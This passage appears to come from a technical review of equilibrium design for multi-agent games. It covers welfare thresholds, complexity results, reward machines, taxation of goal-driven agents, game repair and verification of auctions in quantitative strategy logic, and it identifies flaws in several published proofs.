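A scheme can satisfy the specification and still leave some agents badly off, for example if the principal spends the whole budget on one of them. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore add a welfare threshold t. By their definition, the principal needs a scheme within the budget that meets two conditions:

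1. The scheme is a weak (or strong) implementation of φ.
2. Every equilibrium of the rewarded game has welfare of at least t.

Welfare is either the sum or the minimum of the agents' payoffs, which include the rewards. Even in the weak version, the second condition covers equilibria that violate φ.

Gutierrez and colleagues state that the threshold does not change the complexity for either welfare measure. The weak and strong versions are both PSPACE-complete for LTL. For GR(1), the weak version is NP-complete and the strong version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

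However, their proof for the weak version only checks that some equilibrium satisfies φ and has welfare of at least t. The definition has a condition on every equilibrium, which brings back the extra level of the polynomial hierarchy. We can show this by adding to the tour game an agent that never moves. It gets a large negative payoff until someone leaves and 0 afterwards. With t = 0, every equilibrium meets the threshold exactly when the scheme removes all the endless runs. The weak version as defined is therefore also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for GR(1), even if φ is always true.

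| Condition on the scheme | LTL | GR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Some equilibrium satisfies φ | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Some equilibrium satisfies φ and has welfare of at least t | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Some equilibrium satisfies φ, and all have welfare of at least t | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| All equilibria satisfy φ | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| All equilibria satisfy φ and have welfare of at least t | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

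The proof for the strong version has a similar problem. It checks φ only on equilibria with welfare of at least t, so it overlooks bad equilibria with low welfare. Correcting this does not change the complexity.

### Whether rewards count as welfare

The proofs for the sum also differ from the definition because they add up the original weights without the rewards. This does not change the complexity, but it can change the answers. The table shows some schemes for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

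| Rewards | Cost | Lowest equilibrium sum, with rewards | Lowest equilibrium sum, original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 to each agent in DD | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 to an agent that cooperates alone | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 to each agent in CC, 6 to an agent that cooperates alone | 18 | 12 | 6 |

In the second row, each agent can secure a payoff of 3 by always defecting, so the payoffs in every equilibrium sum to at least 6. The principal meets a threshold of 6 by raising the agents' rewards, without improving their behaviour.

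In the third row, an agent can get 3 by cooperating even if the other always defects, so permanent defection is no longer an equilibrium. The cycle CD, DC, DD still is, and it gives each agent 3 with the rewards and 2 without them. Under the last scheme, an agent gets 6 by cooperating whatever the other agent does, and only CC gives both agents 6. Every equilibrium therefore ends in permanent cooperation.

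Whether welfare should include the rewards depends on what they are and who bears their cost. If the principal's money matters as much as the agents', payments between them cancel out. Total welfare is then the sum of the original weights, so the second scheme does not increase it.

In other cases, it makes sense to count the rewards. In a variant of the robot example, the second robot uses 2 units of energy per move instead of 1, so it averages −½ and eventually runs out of energy. The scheme that prevents collisions raises its average to 0. If the rewards are energy, both robots can now keep going, and an egalitarian threshold of 0 expresses the requirement that they do. Gutierrez and colleagues caution that the long-run average does not depend on any finite beginning, so a robot could still run out of energy early on.

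### Rewards that depend on history

In *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)*, Najib and Perelli (2024) subtract the payments from the designer's payoff. Each state has a weight for the designer, who wants to raise the long-run average of these weights, net of rewards, by more than a given amount. The weak version of the problem considers the best equilibrium for the designer, and the strong version considers the worst. The budget now limits how much the designer pays in any one step.

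Rewards can also depend on what has happened so far. A finite-state machine called a reward machine tracks the run and determines the payments. In the paper's example, a robot carries goods from t to m through either of two side rooms, l and r, and then returns directly to t. It can also turn back from a side room. The designer gets 2 when the robot is in m and 1 when it is in l, and can pay at most 1 per step. Without rewards, the robot may move back and forth between t and r forever, which gives the designer 0.

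A reward machine can give a reward of 1 when the robot reaches m from l and 0 otherwise. The robot then repeats t, l, m, and the designer gets (0 + 1 + 2 − 1)/3 = ⅔. Fixed rewards within the same limit guarantee at most ⅓. A fixed reward in m rewards the robot for either route, and a fixed reward in l encourages it to go back and forth between t and l. The designer could put rewards in both l and m, but would then give two rewards per delivery.

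If the machine rewards only every second delivery, the designer's payoff is 5/6. Rewarding deliveries less often brings this payoff arbitrarily close to 1, but no finite machine reaches 1. Najib and Perelli therefore compute the values only up to a chosen error ε.

They treat the reward machine as the strategy of an extra agent and conclude that both versions can be solved in polynomial time with an NP oracle. The argument works for the weak version, where the designer looks for the best combination of a machine and an equilibrium. In the strong version, the designer wants the machine whose worst equilibrium is best, but the printed procedure finds the worst equilibrium across all machines, including one that never gives a reward. In the delivery example, the result is at most 0, so the procedure outputs that no improvement is possible, although the first machine guarantees ⅔.

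### Taxing agents that have goals

*Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) studies one-shot games in which a principal can tax the actions of agents who either meet or miss their goals. Each agent cares first about its goal and only then about keeping its costs low. Suppose Adélaïde and Barthélémy both want their document to carry two signatures, and they decide at the same time whether to sign. Neither signing is an equilibrium, but a small tax on not signing removes it, because each would avoid the tax by signing. In the only remaining equilibrium, both sign and nobody pays the tax, so the number of agents guaranteed to meet their goal rises from 0 to 2.

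Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, extend taxes to games that go on forever. Agents have LTL goals and long-run average costs. If cᵢ* is the highest cost agent i can incur in a single step, its utility is

- 1 + cᵢ* − costᵢ if it meets its goal, and
- −costᵢ if it does not.

The first number is always at least 1 and the second at most 0, so an agent that can meet its goal by deviating will do so whatever the taxes are. Every equilibrium of a taxed game is therefore also an equilibrium of the game without any costs. The principal can only remove equilibria from that game, whereas rewards in a mean-payoff game can also add new ones.

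The principal can use taxes to make every action equally expensive, so that costs no longer affect anyone's choices. Deciding whether taxes can produce some equilibrium that satisfies the principal's LTL goal then becomes E-Nash for the cost-free game, a 2EXPTIME-complete problem. Taxes that depend on history are no more useful here than fixed ones.

Hyland and colleagues show that when the principal wants all equilibria to satisfy its goal, some goals are achievable only with history-dependent taxes. They also determine exactly when taxes can eliminate every profile in a finite set of bad strategy profiles. Each bad profile must have a deviation that the principal can make attractive, and no chain of these deviations by a single agent may return to the run where it started, because the agent's costs would have to fall at every step and still end where they began. A cycle is possible when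 two agents alternate deviations, as in matching pennies. The problem is 2EXPTIME-hard, and Hyland and colleagues suspect that it is even harder.

Agents may also respond to taxes by paying one another, a case that Turrini (2013), in *Endogenous games with goals*, analyses.

### Repairing the game itself

A designer with more authority can change the agents' goals. *Repairing Multi-Player Games*, by Almagor, Avni and Kupferman, assigns a cost to each change to an agent's set of target states. The designer's reward depends on which agents the resulting equilibrium satisfies, and can be, for example, the number of satisfied agents. The problem is to find changes that cost at most p and lead to an equilibrium with a reward of at least q.

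Their example is a file-sharing system with two users. Each requests a file either from the other user or from a slow repository. If only one user asks the other, only the one who asks is satisfied. If both ask the repository, neither is satisfied. If they ask each other, each chooses a bit, and the two bits determine who gets the file. The system has no equilibrium, because an unsatisfied user can always change its request or its bit and get the file.

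One change is enough to create an equilibrium. Suppose the second user now accepts a file from the repository when the first user asks it directly. Both users are satisfied in that outcome, so neither has a reason to deviate.

For any number of agents, repair is NP-complete for most of the goals and cost functions in the paper. One exception, which takes polynomial time, is when agents have Büchi goals and the designer can freely decide some states' status but cannot change the others. Adding the welfare reward does not change the complexity in any case. All these results concern whether one good equilibrium exists, and they assume that the designer can recommend it.

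After the repair, the second user gets the same slow service as before and counts as satisfied only because the designer lowered the standard. This is reasonable if the user's owner agrees that slow delivery is good enough. Otherwise, the higher count of satisfied users does not reflect a real improvement in welfare.

The paper also considers two repairs that don't change the goals. The designer can redirect transitions, for example by giving a lock to a different program, or pay to control some agents completely. Both problems are at least as hard as changing the goals.

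### Verifying mechanisms in a quantitative logic

Another approach is to write down the rules of a mechanism, such as an auction, and check its welfare with a general-purpose logic. Strategy logic extends temporal logic with variables for strategies, so it can express that the agents have strategies from which none of them gains by deviating. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) presents SL[F], a quantitative version whose formulas take values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. Arbitrary functions on these values replace "and", "or" and "not".

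With payoffs uᵢ scaled to this range, a designer can write utilitarian welfare as the average (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n and egalitarian welfare as the minimum. A comparison function expresses the equilibrium condition, and the quantifiers determine whether the formula gives the best or worst welfare in equilibrium.

A second-price auction shows why this choice matters. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob, bids range from 0 to 1, and Bob wins ties. In one equilibrium, both bid what the item is worth to them, and Ann wins. In another, Bob bids 1 and Ann bids 0, so Bob gets the item for nothing and Ann cannot outbid him. If we count the seller's revenue as part of welfare, the payments cancel out, so total welfare is 0.8 in the first equilibrium and 0.5 in the second. A formula that requires high welfare in only some equilibrium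 could be satisfied by the first, so it would not rule out the second.

According to *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023), other researchers have used SL[F] both to check given mechanisms and to generate new ones from a specification. The logic can express many properties that a reward scheme's specification cannot, including welfare. But its temporal operators are "next" and "until", so it is better suited to auctions that end with a result than to systems judged by long-run averages. Bidders also rarely know what an item is worth to others, and strategy logic is undecidable in general under such imperfect information, although some restricted forms remain decidable.

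*Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) develops logics for auctions in which buyers spread news of the sale through their social network. It shows that checking a property can be PSPACE-hard even with a single seller, by translating quantified Boolean formulas into such auctions.

### What the principal has to know

Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the principal knows the whole game, including every agent's weights. This is a strong assumption when the agents belong to different owners, who may also have a reason to lie. If the first robot's owner claims that square (1,0) is muddy and costs 5 extra per visit, the principal will think it has to pay more than 5 to keep the robot there. Mechanism design addresses this by requiring that agents gain nothing from misreporting their preferences, but equilibrium design has no such requirement.

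The principal does not always need exact weights, though. A reward of 1 keeps the first robot in (1,0) as long as the true extra cost of that square is less than 1. The principal therefore needs only an upper bound on the cost, and it can compensate for its uncertainty by offering a larger reward.

Adiga, Kraus and colleagues study Boolean games in which the principal doesn't know the agents' goals and infers them by imposing a series of taxes. They use a graph of overlaps between the agents' goals to determine when a given tax leads to an equilibrium. A colouring of this graph then lets the principal infer many agents' goals at once. This method suits a principal who can experiment before the outcomes matter, but agents that foresee the experiment might behave differently to influence later taxes.

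A second objection is that rewards may not be comparable with the agents' payoffs. The sum wᵢ(s) + κᵢ(s) only makes sense if both numbers are in the same units. If the second agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma multiplies its weights by 10, the rewards it needs also grow tenfold, and the scheme that pays both agents in DD costs 2 + 20 = 22 instead of 4. If the agent has only switched from one currency to another, the principal can convert the payments and the real cost stays the same. But if the weights measure something that money cannot buy for the agent, such as a robot's battery charge, there may be no conversion rate.

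The principal can avoid this problem by paying in whatever the weights already measure, such as energy for the robots. Taxing agents that put their goals first also avoids part of the problem, because the principal doesn't need to know how much money a goal is worth, only which of two outcomes costs an agent less when the agent meets its goal in both or in neither. But no tax can make such an agent give up its goal for the benefit of the group.
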